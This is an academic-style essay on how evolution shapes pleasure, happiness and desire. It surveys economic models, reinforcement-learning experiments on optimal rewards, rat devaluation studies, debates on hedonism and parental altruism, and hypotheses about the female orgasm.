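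The argument assumes that the animal uses the same rule to turn every kind of signal into a belief. If selection could fit a separate rule to each situation, it could correct the animal's beliefs, and the animal would then need only a desire for offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels concede that a single rule is unrealistic, but reply that any real brain has far fewer rules than the situations it meets. This is plausible for our ancestors. A modern couple who use contraceptive pills, by contrast, may understand conception very well. Their desire for sex no longer makes up for ignorance about reproduction, but they inherited that desire from ancestors for whom it probably did.

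Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A hunter may be a good judge of whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, because herds and hazards change quickly and the hunter can observe them. But the hunter may judge poorly whether to pass up a steak that is already on the fire, because someone who has never lived through a famine can easily feel too safe. Fitness is then highest if the hunter's beliefs influence hunting more than eating. This could happen if leaving a steak within reach uneaten made the hunter miserable, but leaving a live animal unhunted did not. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that something similar happens when sexual desire carries people away. If they are right, such inner conflict would have served our ancestors well, so it is not a product of mismatch.

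### Wanting offspring and something else

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, vary what a creature knows and how flexible its desires are. If the creature knows everything relevant, including what it could have learned from its ancestors' history, a desire for offspring is enough to make it choose correctly. If its desires adjust to every detail of its surroundings, it also chooses correctly, but as an automaton that wants one exact act at each moment and doesn't need to reason. Rayo and Robson think humans are closest to a creature that knows its surroundings but lacks the ancestral information and has largely fixed desires.

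They prove that such a creature can still make the best possible choice if it wants offspring plus something else. Suppose it must choose an amount of food, *x*, and its fitness falls with the square of the distance between *x* and an ideal amount it does not know. Ancestral experience points to an amount *s*, and the creature's own observations point to *t*. The best choice is the weighted average λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ is the ancestral information's share of the total precision. The creature makes this choice if it maximises its expected offspring minus a penalty of (λ / (1 − λ))(*x* − *s*)².

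For example, let *s* be 10 and *t* be 20, and let the ancestral information be three times as precise as the creature's own, so that λ is 0.75. The best choice is 12.5. A creature that cared only about offspring would go by its own observations and choose 20. A creature with the penalty becomes more reluctant as it moves away from 10, and settles on 12.5 without knowing why. If the ancestral information is worthless, or the creature's own is perfect, the penalty disappears and a desire for offspring alone is enough.

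Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall, because there are so many to cross, but hikers worry more about polar bears. An inherited fear of large animals with fangs works well because there is rarely a good reason to approach one. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better if that decision depends on what they can see.

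In this model the creature values food partly for its own sake. It would give up some expected offspring to have more food, even though its choices were the fittest available in ancestral conditions. Rayo and Robson connect this with the fall in birth rates as incomes rose, and they accept that the mechanism may no longer be the best one now that people have contraception. But birth rates could have fallen for other reasons, such as parents choosing to spend more on each child. Rayo and Robson model only the best result evolution could reach, not the evolutionary process.

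The models are also limited because both pairs of economists usually include reproductive success among the things their creatures want. They explain why a creature would want food or sex as well as offspring, but usually not why it might lack any desire for offspring. In Rayo and Robson's example, that desire disappears only when the creature's own information is worthless. This limitation matters mainly for people, who have the idea of offspring and may decide against having any.

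### What should a limited learner find rewarding?

Besides lacking information, animals learn slowly and die before they have finished learning. Computer scientists have studied how such limits affect what a creature should find rewarding. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program that need not feel anything tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring it more of a numerical reward.

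Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define an optimal reward function for a given learner. Let *A* be the learner, *R* the set of reward functions it could have, and *P* the probabilities of the various environments in which it might find itself. A life in one of these environments produces a history, *h*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, such as the number of offspring. Then:

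best reward function = arg max over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*) | *A*, *r*, *P*]

The best reward function *r* in *R* is the one that gives the learner the highest average fitness over many lives in environments drawn from *P*. Since *R* includes a function that rewards fitness directly, the best function cannot do worse than that one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does better, and by how much.

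In the first experiment, the learner lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry and none for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and the ideal penalty was small, about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some other functions rewarded being free of thirst so heavily that the learner spent far more time in that state but had lower fitness.

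In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues later hid the food in two boxes. The learner had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the learner did during that time could directly add to its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave opening boxes a higher reward than other things the learner could do while hungry. Learners with this function moved back and forth opening empty boxes, and when food arrived they already knew how to get it. Learners with the best fitness-based function mostly stayed beside one box. Some functions encouraged opening so strongly that the learners did not stop to eat.

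The most extreme result came from a simulated bird with a false model of its world. The bird searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and could not see the worm until it got there. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned as if what it could currently observe was all it needed to know, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. Birds that valued only eating got stuck, and averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. Birds that moved at random averaged 60.5, and birds with the best reward function averaged 408.7. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not recently done in the same place.

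The researchers designed these toy worlds so that drinking, play or exploration would be useful, and they found the best reward functions by systematic search rather than by simulating evolution. But the results show that wanting fitness directly can be a poor way for a limited learner to achieve it. Singh and colleagues note that a learner could rely on a simple reward for fitness if it lived long enough in an unchanging world and its learning method was sure to find the best behaviour eventually. Even this learner might lose fitness while it was learning.

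On this account, sex and childhood play both merely predict reproductive success. They differ only in degree, with sex more directly connected to it.

### Letting rewards evolve

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates creatures whose reward functions evolve without anyone selecting the best ones. The creatures gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. A creature with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die, though the risk of death rises with age. The child receives 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a copy of the parent's reward function with random changes. The function has one weight for food and one for movement, and each creature learns throughout its life how to get more reward.

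Starting from random weights, the populations evolved a positive reward for food. The reward for movement sometimes became slightly negative, rather like fatigue, and sometimes strongly positive. The positive reward for movement surprised the researchers, because a creature that finds movement rewarding can waste energy. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. Rewards for poor food, which gave a fifth of the normal energy, and for poisonous food, which reduced the creature's energy, were less stable than the reward for normal food.

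Selection did not produce a single result for movement in this simulation, which is a reason for caution about models that solve directly for the best possible reward function. Abrantes and colleagues also point out that when creatures evolve together, the fitness of each depends on what the others do, so the best reward function keeps changing as their behaviour changes. Rewards may therefore always lag somewhat behind fitness, and mismatch can arise without modern technology.

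### Why happiness is relative and fades

Real nervous systems limit how strong a pleasure can be, which the discussion so far has ignored. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2004) uses such limits to explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours.

They compare natural selection to an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and therefore pays by results. The pay is happiness, which ranges only from 0 to 1. The results are things that went with fitness in ancestral conditions, such as food, health and sex, and they depend on both effort and luck. People also make small errors when they compare options, so they may overlook a tiny difference in expected happiness. Given these limits, happiness motivates best if it changes sharply where effort makes a difference. Similarly, a kitchen scale with a hundred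 marks is more useful if the marks cover one kilogram rather than a tonne.

The solution is a step function, with happiness equal to 1 if the results are at least as good as someone making the ideal effort would expect, and 0 otherwise. This standard must change whenever the expected results change. For example, if yesterday's haul is a gatherer's best guide to today's, someone who goes from 10 fruits a day to 20 is happy on the day of the increase, but from then on needs at least 20 to be happy.

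Neighbours' results can also be informative, because everyone in an area has the same weather. Whether 15 fruits is a good haul depends on whether others found 10 or 20 that day. If past results and neighbours' results both matter, a person is happy when their own gain since yesterday is at least as large as the average gain. If the neighbours become permanently richer, the person feels envy at first, but in the simplest version of the model it lasts only one period, because the neighbours' new wealth then becomes part of what the person expects.

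Rayo and Becker cite studies in which people in rich countries soon got used to higher incomes, and in which workers' satisfaction with their pay depended on what their colleagues earned. They built the model to explain such findings, so the findings are not an independent test of it. Their more distinctive prediction is that people also get used to their neighbours' success, but they infer this from three rough generalisations about income and happiness, not from a study that measured it directly. They also make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that happiness has fixed limits, which is the only reason it is all or nothing in the model. They note that it would vary more smoothly if extreme emotions became gradually more burdensome. The second is that people act only for the happiness they will feel at the end of the current period.

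In Rayo and Becker's model, people pursue happiness itself, whereas in Samuelson and Swinkels's, animals value eating. Whether real creatures are more like the first or the second is a separate question. If someone does aim at lasting happiness, this mechanism works against them, because it moves the standard each time they reach it. That keeps them striving, which may have been good for their ancestors' fitness, but success does not bring the contentment they hoped for.

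### The happiness we expect and the happiness we get

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that people tend not to foresee that their happiness will fade because they might not try so hard if they did. They distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which is what the person feels from the outcome. As an example, they cite David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people expect to be much happier in California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else.

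In Robson and Samuelson's model, a person makes one choice now and another later, and both affect fitness. As in Rayo and Becker's model, utility has an upper and a lower limit, and people cannot reliably detect small differences in it. Suppose that the best choices bring an average of 10 units of fitness in each period. When making the first choice, the person expects to be happy if the total exceeds 20. Once the first result is known, no later choice can change it, but the person still needs an incentive to do well in the second period, so the total needed for happiness becomes the first result plus 10.

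Suppose a person is lucky enough to get 14 units in the first period but gets only 8 in the second. They would have been delighted in advance with a total of 22, but their standard has since risen to 24, so they are miserable. If they get 6 units and then 12, they are happy with a total of 18 that would have looked like a failure in advance, because their standard has dropped to 16.

Someone who foresaw these shifts would have a weaker reason to choose well at the start. If the first choice does not affect how much they can gain in the second period, they can expect to be equally happy whatever they choose, because the standard will adjust. Foresight can also lead to overinvestment. In one of Robson and Samuelson's examples, a person can invest any amount from 0 to 1, giving up fitness now for a benefit later. If the early loss carries over in full into the second period, someone with the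 usual illusion invests 0.5 and gains 0.5 units of fitness overall. Someone who foresees that a lower standard will make up for the early loss ignores that loss, invests the maximum and gains no fitness overall.

Some evidence supports the limits on utility. Robson and Samuelson cite experiments in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres responded more strongly as electrical stimulation increased, but only up to a point, and psychologists have long known that people confuse stimuli that are nearly the same. This evidence does not show that the gap between expected and actual happiness evolved to provide better incentives. People might simply be bad at predicting their feelings, as they are at predicting much else.

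Robson and Samuelson do not conclude that people should correct the illusion. In their model, correcting it can only lower fitness. They add that conscious beings have no obligation to maximise their fitness, but they also see no reason to treat experienced utility as the proper measure of well-being. Psychologists could test the model's prediction that people who learn to give more weight to their experienced utility should appear more patient, because they will give less weight to present sacrifices and pleasures that a shift in their standards will soon cancel.

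## How can a feeling that signals fitness become an end in itself?

An animal that enjoys eating may want the food or the pleasure. In ordinary conditions, it gets fed either way. But when the pleasure is available without the nourishment, an animal that wants only the pleasure has no reason to look for food.

Moncoucy and colleagues argue that feelings began as signals of what was good for an organism, and that some organisms later came to pursue them for their own sake.

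### From signal to target

The argument starts from the premise that no organism can observe its own fitness. Some traits carry information about fitness, but often only for others. A peahen can judge from a peacock's tail that he is strong, and a predator can see that he will be easy to grab, but the peacock learns nothing from it. Feelings, in contrast, are private signals. Thirst signals to an animal that its body is short of water and prompts it to drink, and the feeling grows more unpleasant as the shortage gets worse.

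A signal is useful only if something responds to it. Moncoucy and colleagues therefore suppose that other systems, including those for attention, memory and learning, evolved alongside feelings. These systems let an animal recognise what came before a pain and avoid it next time, rather than only escape the pain. They also let it weigh one feeling against another, as rats do when they put up with cold to reach tastier food.

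An animal that learns in this way works for outcomes because of how they feel, since it cannot perceive their benefit to its fitness. Moncoucy and colleagues infer that the animal comes to value the feelings intrinsically, for their own sake. If it can also remember and compare different ways of getting a feeling, it may seek the feeling in situations where it no longer signals anything useful. Moncoucy and colleagues think this is why people run ultramarathons and binge-watch television.

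A creature may be moved by a feeling without wanting the feeling itself. A low fuel gauge makes a driver want petrol, but bending the needle would not satisfy the driver. To show that a feeling has become an end, we need evidence that the creature would be satisfied by the feeling even without what it signals.

### Valued and valuable

The argument builds on a proposal in *Consciousness matters* (Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, 2022) that every conscious experience has value for the one who has it, apart from anything it leads to. They call this phenomenal worthiness. They compare a patient who receives nutrients through a drip with one who eats an unappetising hospital meal. Both get what their bodies need, but the second also has the taste, the smell and the act of eating, which seem to be worth something in themselves. Similarly, a person may like one wine and dislike another with the same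 number of calories.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also use a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert. Suppose someone offers you a large reward for giving up all experience. You would behave exactly as you do now but feel nothing. They expect most people to refuse, except perhaps to save a loved one or cure cancer. They conclude that experience has intrinsic value and, because things with value typically guide behaviour, that it has a function.

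The refusal shows that people value experience, but not that experience is valuable, since people can value worthless things. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, imagines a man, Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We could explain Kurt's whole psychology this way even if nothing were holy. The refusal also doesn't show that experience has a function. By stipulation, someone who accepted the offer would behave exactly as before, and so would leave just as many descendants.

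A creature's ends can diverge from fitness as long as it values an experience, whether or not the experience is good in any other sense. So "intrinsic value" in these papers is best read as a claim about what the creature cares about.

### Mismatch and shortcuts

A feeling can lose its connection with fitness in two ways. In a mismatch, the environment changes but the feeling stays the same. In a shortcut, the animal learns to get the feeling without its usual cause, and Moncoucy and colleagues give masturbation as an example.

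Shortcuts, in which an animal gives up the usual cause of a feeling but keeps the feeling, are the only good evidence that the feeling has become the goal. This behavior would make little sense if the animal wanted only the usual cause. In a mismatch, the animal keeps doing what its ancestors did, and it would do so whether it wanted the sweet food or only the taste.

Sex with contraception partly resembles both. As in a mismatch, sex no longer leads to reproduction, but here the couple chose to separate the two so they could have the pleasure or closeness without a child.

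Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, if inspectors judge schools by exam results, teachers may drill pupils for the exam, and the results become a poorer guide to what the pupils understand.

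The law fits shortcuts better than mismatches. When sweet plants with no nutritional value spread, sweetness becomes a worse guide to food even though no animal has exploited it. The law also describes only a tendency. Animals pursued pleasures for a very long time while most of those pleasures kept tracking what was good for them, because an animal with few ways to get a feeling can hardly get it without its usual cause. Moncoucy and colleagues allow for this by saying that feelings separate from fitness only in creatures with enough behavioural flexibility and cognitive complexity.

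### A runaway process?

Moncoucy and colleagues borrow the phrase "fighter for ends" from James, who used it to describe consciousness and thought that many of those ends would not exist without it. On this view, relief becomes an end for a thirsty animal because it matters to the animal. The animal does not merely take over an existing end, since natural selection has no ends of its own.

They conclude that consciousness is better described as a runaway process than as a spandrel. It probably began as an adaptation, or at least as an indirect product of selection, and then gave rise to behaviour that can persist despite its effect on fitness. They compare it to sexual selection, which Darwin and some later biologists regarded as partly independent of natural selection. For instance, females' preference for ornament can favour males with tails that make survival harder.

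The comparison holds for the order of events, since the signal came first and the independent pursuit later, but it is misleading about how the process spreads. Ornamented males pass on their ornaments because they father more young. People who give up reproduction for the sake of an experience leave fewer descendants, so their taste for it cannot spread in the same way. It can spread by imitation, or persist because selection has not had time to remove it. A pursuit can escalate within a lifetime or a culture, even while selection acts against any heritable tendency to have fewer descendants because of it.

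### How feelings set goals in rats

Dickinson, who proposed the test for whether a rat's lever-pressing has a goal, and the psychologist Bernard Balleine developed the hedonic interface theory of how feelings and goals are connected. An animal's hunger or nausea is a condition of its body, while its plans depend on what it knows about actions and their results. They propose that pleasure and disgust link the two. When the animal eats something, it learns from the experience how good that food is in its present condition. It stores this as the food's value and uses it in later decisions, a process they call incentive learning.

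Suppose someone eats melon for the first time and is sick the same evening. According to the theory, they may go to buy another melon the next day because they still remember it as good. They stop wanting it only when they taste it again and find it disgusting.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested this kind of prediction on 16 thirsty rats. To earn a drink, half the rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. After 12 training sessions with water as the reward, the rats earned sugar solution for one session. Immediately afterwards, the researchers injected all of them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The next day they took away the lever and chain and gave eight of the rats 30 small servings of the sugar solution, while the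 other eight got water. The day after that, all the rats had the lever and chain back for half an hour, but nothing they did earned a drink, so they had to rely on what they had already learned.

The rats that had re-tasted the sugar performed the first action in the sequence significantly less often than the rats that had tasted only water. Illness alone had not been enough to reduce this action. When the researchers later let the rats earn sugar solution again, both groups cut back to a similar degree, so a stronger aversion in one group did not cause the earlier difference.

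Retasting the sugar, however, made no difference to the action closest to the reward. In a companion experiment, eight rats that received the injection straight after the sugar performed this action less than eight that received it six hours later, although neither group had tasted the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that cues associated with the reward drive the last action directly, while earlier actions depend on the stored value. This would also explain why rats adjusted without retasting in experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla. His rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, unlike those in earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step.

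Motivation can also change before an animal tastes the reward again. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that a cue predicted a salt solution they found disgusting, about three times as strong as seawater. When the rats later became short of salt for the first time, they were drawn to the cue at once, before tasting any salt in that state.

The experiment with sugar and illness supports the claim that experience helps to set an animal's goals, at least for actions some way from the reward. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because the researchers counted actions and had to infer that the sugar now tasted unpleasant. It also does not show that the feeling was the goal. The rats changed how hard they worked for sugar solution, but they may have wanted the solution itself rather than the pleasure of tasting it.

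Moncoucy and colleagues accept much of the hedonic interface theory but are unsure about Dickinson and Balleine's claim that the stored value involves no feeling. If that claim is right, a rat can work for sugar without feeling anything about it at the time.

### Could a creature without feelings do the same?

It seems that an unfelt internal signal could rank outcomes and train an animal just as well as pleasure does. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, quotes Fodor's remark that, as far as anyone knows, our minds could do everything they do without being conscious. Moncoucy and colleagues grant that this is possible in principle. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also accept that not all valuation is conscious. A bacterium moves towards food because evolution has equipped it to, but it does not care about the food.

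Moncoucy and colleagues reply that some behaviour makes sense only if we mention the experience. People who seek a pleasure are trying to have a feeling they remember enjoying, not to stimulate the opioid receptors in their brains. This is true, but it does not show that the feeling has any effect beyond those of the brain activity. Someone who wants a glass of water may never have heard of hydrogen, and yet water is H₂O. Likewise, a feeling could be a process in the brain even if the people who want it do not think of it that way.

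Moncoucy and colleagues also cite experiments by Skora and colleagues in which people had to learn to tell from a symbol's shape which actions would be rewarded. Moncoucy and colleagues take the results to show that such learning requires awareness, and conjecture that this is because rewards must be felt to be fully effective. But even if people must be aware of the shape to learn, it doesn't follow that they must feel the reward.

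Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry describe a patient known as TN, who was blind after damage to the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He walked down a long corridor and avoided the obstacles in it, but he still needed a guide in everyday life, even after people told him about this ability. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry infer that he lacked the motivation to use it because he had no visual experience. Humphrey's work with a monkey called Helen complicates this inference. A surgeon had removed her primary visual cortex, and Humphrey thinks she had no visual sensations. Seven years after he began working with her, she ran around an arena, dodged obstacles and picked up peanuts, although she stumbled about as if blind when frightened. If Humphrey is right about her sensations, a lack of visual experience may reduce confidence without removing the motivation to act.

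Ends can diverge from fitness without consciousness. In Singh and colleagues' work, the agents that opened boxes most persistently neglected to eat, and there is no reason to think they felt anything. Consciousness may still affect whether what an agent pursues matters to it.

### Hidden benefits and hidden pleasures

Another objection is that an ingenious biologist can find a benefit in any apparently useless pleasure. Music might strengthen social bonds, for example. Moncoucy and colleagues answer that people may have taken up such activities because they enjoyed them, and that the benefits may have come later, as exaptations. They add that only research can settle individual cases.

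The reply defends their claim about motives, since someone who plays the violin for pleasure is not aiming at reproduction, even if the music also attracts a mate. But it does not show that pursuing pleasure reduces reproductive success, and their paper gives no evidence of this for most of its examples.

Hedonists, who think that people pursue only pleasure, can similarly appeal to hidden pleasures. If a man gives money to a stranger, a hedonist can say that he did it for the warm feeling. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, discusses the claim by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson that experiments in social psychology cannot refute such explanations, because someone can always invent another internal reward. The pleasure an act brings is therefore weak evidence that pleasure was its goal.

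### Pleasure as a teacher

Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, holds that pleasure is usually a pseudo-goal, which merely describes how a system works, rather than a goal the system represents and pursues. An engineer may design a heating system to use little fuel, but the thermostat regulates only the temperature, so saving fuel is a pseudo-goal of the system. In his view, people want esteem, sex, power or love, and pleasure helps them learn which of these are worth pursuing.

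Castelfranchi has two objections to hedonism. People reach many goals without any pleasure, such as carrying out an unpleasant duty, and engineers can build machines that pursue goals, and succeed or fail at them, without feeling pleasure. The machines show that pursuing a goal does not require pleasure, but a creature that does feel pleasure might still make it a goal. Castelfranchi agrees that this happens, and says it is what makes someone a true hedonist.

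Castelfranchi can therefore accept that a feeling sometimes becomes an end, which is all that Moncoucy and colleagues need for their main conclusion. His main disagreement is with Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, who say that we act mostly to bring about rewarding experiences and avoid bad ones. On their account, we eat mainly to feel satisfied. Castelfranchi agrees that people seldom eat for proteins and vitamins, but he lists hunger and habit as motives alongside pleasure.

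Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, shows how pleasure might work as a teacher. Digestion takes a long time, so an animal cannot easily learn which of its actions led to a nourishing meal. A pleasant taste provides an early guess. In Dayan's model, the animal learns from a prediction error, δ, each time it moves from one state to the next:

δ = *r* + (φ_next − φ_now) + (*V*_next − *V*_now)

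Here *r* is the nutritional value that the gut signals, φ is the provisional estimate based on taste, and *V* is the value the animal has learned. The animal changes *V*_now by a fraction of δ. Because φ enters only as a difference, any value that taste adds early is later subtracted.

Suppose a sound precedes a very sweet drink with no nutrients. Let φ be 2 while the animal tastes the drink and 0 before and after, and let the animal correct its values by 40 per cent of each error. In a simplified model with one step between tasting and digestion, the sound's learned value rises to 0.8 after the first drink and 0.96 after the second. But the animal is also learning that nothing nourishing follows the taste, so the sound's value falls to 0.52 after five drinks and 0.08 after ten, and eventually reaches zero. In Dayan's own simulation, which compares three flavours, the sweet, empty flavour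 also becomes attractive quickly and then loses its value, while a nutritious flavour that is not sweet gains value slowly and keeps it. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested this comparison.

The body can correct a misleading pleasure through experience only if it later receives a better signal. The gut can detect that a drink contained no nutrients, but no organ detects that sex failed to produce descendants. A couple who use contraception can therefore enjoy sex for decades without receiving any signal that would cancel its value. Even nutrition is only a proxy for fitness, so an animal with perfectly corrected tastes could still eat well and have no offspring.

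De Font-Reaulx goes further than Castelfranchi and argues that pursuing the signal is normally a mistake. In his account, reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to obtain. They resemble the retinal signals we use to judge distance, which we would gain nothing by producing artificially. Someone who stimulates their own reward system is in effect creating an optical illusion. This would explain why people regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can resist it on reflection. It would also explain why someone who reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories may want it less.

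Basic value is whatever plays this role in a person's motivation. It need not be fitness, so a person's ends can still diverge from those of selection. De Font-Reaulx also accepts that learning fails when the signals are systematically misleading. His account explains people who regret their pleasures better than people who don't. A couple who understand contraception are not mistaken about what sex will lead to. If they still want the pleasure, it seems to be one of the things they value.

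### Wanting the child, not the feeling

People seem to want many things other than feelings, most obviously their children's welfare. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection would have favoured such desires. They compare parents who want their children to do well for its own sake with parents who want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but who feel good when their children thrive and bad when they suffer. Parents could also have both motives. Wanting a child's welfare for its own sake is psychologically altruistic, but it can still raise the parent's fitness.

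Sober and Wilson see no advantage for hedonism in how available the design was to selection or how much energy it uses, and they think a direct desire for the child's welfare is more reliable. The hedonistic parent looks after the child only if believing that the child is in trouble causes distress, and this link will sometimes fail. The pleasure of seeing the child do well must also exceed the pleasure of eating chocolate ice cream or having one's temples massaged, or the parent will choose those instead.

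Stich (2006) replies in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* that selection has often relied on this kind of link between beliefs and feelings. The belief that a bear is near causes fear, and fear leads people to protect themselves. Selection could in principle have given us a direct desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger, but it gave us fear. Anger and disgust work in a similar way. Stich adds that neither of Sober and Wilson's points affects a parent who helps in order to avoid feeling bad later, since this parent acts on a prediction and does not need to be in distress now.

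Stich's examples show that selection can produce important behaviour through feelings, and they weaken the claim that such links are too unreliable. They do not show that people act for the sake of those feelings. Someone running from a bear usually wants to get away from the bear, not just to stop being afraid, so a pill that removed only the fear would be a poor substitute for escape. Similarly, distress at a child's crying may make a parent want to help the child without making relief the parent's goal.

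There is a better reason to expect parents to desire their child's welfare directly. A parent who wanted only relief from their own distress could get it by moving out of earshot or taking a sedative. The more clever and flexible such a parent is, the more readily they would find these methods, and the more danger their child would be in. A parent who wants the child to be well has no reason to use them, because they don't help the child.

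Even this does not prove that parents have the direct desire. Stich considers one of Sober and Wilson's arguments a serious challenge to hedonism, but says that it assumes a particular cognitive architecture, or arrangement of the systems that produce action, and that recent cognitive science casts doubt on this assumption. The argument from shortcuts is open to a similar reply. Selection might have made parents who seek relief as dependable as loving ones by leaving them unable to act on the thought that anything except helping would bring relief, however much evidence they had.

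If people do want things other than pleasure, the argument of Moncoucy and colleagues covers only some of the ends that diverge from selection's. Castelfranchi's account allows for the others. In that account, selection favoured people's internal goals for their effects, but people can pursue the goals without producing the effects, for instance by having sex without insemination. The goal might be a feeling or a lover's company. A couple who adopt a child may want that child to flourish and care little about how parenthood feels. If they would otherwise have had children of their own, their love for the adopted child may lower their fitness. They may still have learned what to love through their feelings, just as tasting the sugar changed what the rats worked for.

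## Is women's orgasm a byproduct of selection on men?

Sexual pleasure in general is unlikely to be an evolutionary byproduct, but women's orgasm is a more plausible candidate, and researchers have studied it more than any other pleasure that might be a byproduct. A man's orgasm normally accompanies ejaculation, so it clearly contributes to fatherhood. But women can conceive without an orgasm, and they often have orgasms from sexual activity that cannot lead to conception.

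Older medical traditions held that orgasm, or at least arousal, played a part in conception for women as well as men, as Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa recount in *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology* (2022). In 1843 Theodor Bischoff found the scars of ovulation in a female dog that had never mated, evidence that some mammals release eggs without having sex. Women turned out to be among them, which left their orgasm with no known role in reproduction.

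### The byproduct hypothesis

Symons proposed in 1979 that women can have orgasms because orgasm is an adaptation in men. Gould later gave the idea a basis in embryology, and the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defended it in *The Case of the Female Orgasm* (2005), which examines more than a dozen explanations.

Male and female embryos start out with the same parts. One of them, a small bud called the genital tubercle, grows into the glans of the penis in a male and into the clitoris in a female. Selection favoured the nerves and reflexes that produce orgasm and ejaculation in men, since men who had them fathered children. Women develop from the same embryonic parts, so they acquired many of the same nerves and reflexes and the pleasure that goes with them. The reverse is true of nipples, which women need to feed infants and men have because both sexes share the same early development.

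The hypothesis fits the fact that many women don't reliably have orgasms during intercourse. Lloyd told The New York Times that 25 per cent of women say they almost always have an orgasm during intercourse, while 30 per cent say they rarely or never do, including the 10 per cent who say they never have one in any circumstances. Sherlock, Sidari and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the mate-choice hypothesis of the female orgasm*, asked 103 women how often they had orgasms during intercourse, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (always). The average was about 2.8 for intercourse alone and about 4 when the women also stimulated the clitoris by hand.

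Lloyd argues that if selection had favoured orgasm during intercourse, women would have it consistently. Puts and Dawood (2006) reply in *The Evolution of Female Orgasm* that running speed and intelligence also vary widely, although selection has probably favoured both. The biologist Randy Thornhill takes the variation in women's orgasm as support for his own adaptive theory that women respond differently to men they prefer. This variation is therefore weak evidence for the byproduct hypothesis, because at least one rival theory also predicts it.

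Critics also say that women's orgasm is too impressive to be a byproduct. Puts, Dawood and Welling (2012), in *Why Women Have Orgasms*, point out that a trait with a use in only one sex usually shrinks in the other. Female leopard geckos, for example, have useless versions of the male's paired copulatory organs, with less than a twentieth of the cross-section. Women's orgasms are not weak versions of men's, and in one study 43 per cent of women said they usually had more than one. Quillette's *Naturally selective female orgasm and female sexual selection* (2022) similarly argues that women's orgasm is more complex than men's and is associated with several functions related to fertility.

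This objection has some force, but a reflex differs from an organ. A gecko that loses useless tissue saves the energy needed to grow it. If women's orgasm depends on nerve circuits that men need, switching it off in women might take a special mutation and bring little benefit.

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy objected that the byproduct hypothesis treats female sexuality as a mere consequence of male sexuality, and pointed out that selection can act separately on organs that share an origin. Lloyd replied that whether a trait has a biological function says nothing about its value. Both points are right, and caribou illustrate Hrdy's point about selection. Female caribou probably first grew antlers because males did, but their antlers have a different shape, grow at a different time of year and help them compete for feeding sites. Women's orgasm could likewise have begun as a byproduct and then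 acquired a use.

### Does orgasm help sperm reach the egg?

One possible function of women's orgasm is to help sperm reach the egg. In *The Naked Ape*, the zoologist Desmond Morris suggested that orgasm leaves a woman tired enough to stay lying down, so she loses less semen. Others have proposed that orgasm makes the womb contract and draw sperm in, an idea that dates from 1854.

Puts and colleagues support this with a chain of findings. Orgasm releases the hormone oxytocin, and when researchers gave women oxytocin, waves of contraction in the womb grew stronger and moved inwards. In the fertile part of the cycle, these waves carried a fluid resembling semen towards the oviduct on the side about to release an egg. Women who showed this one-sided transport were more likely to become pregnant later.

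One step in this argument is weak because the women received far more oxytocin than an orgasm is likely to release. They also weren't sexually aroused, which might have changed the result. Puts and colleagues accept Roy Levin's point about the dose and agree with him that someone should measure transport with and without a natural orgasm. Lloyd also cites two older studies that found no fluid passing through the cervix after orgasm. But both studies used a cap over the cervix, which Puts and Dawood think may have blocked the flow.

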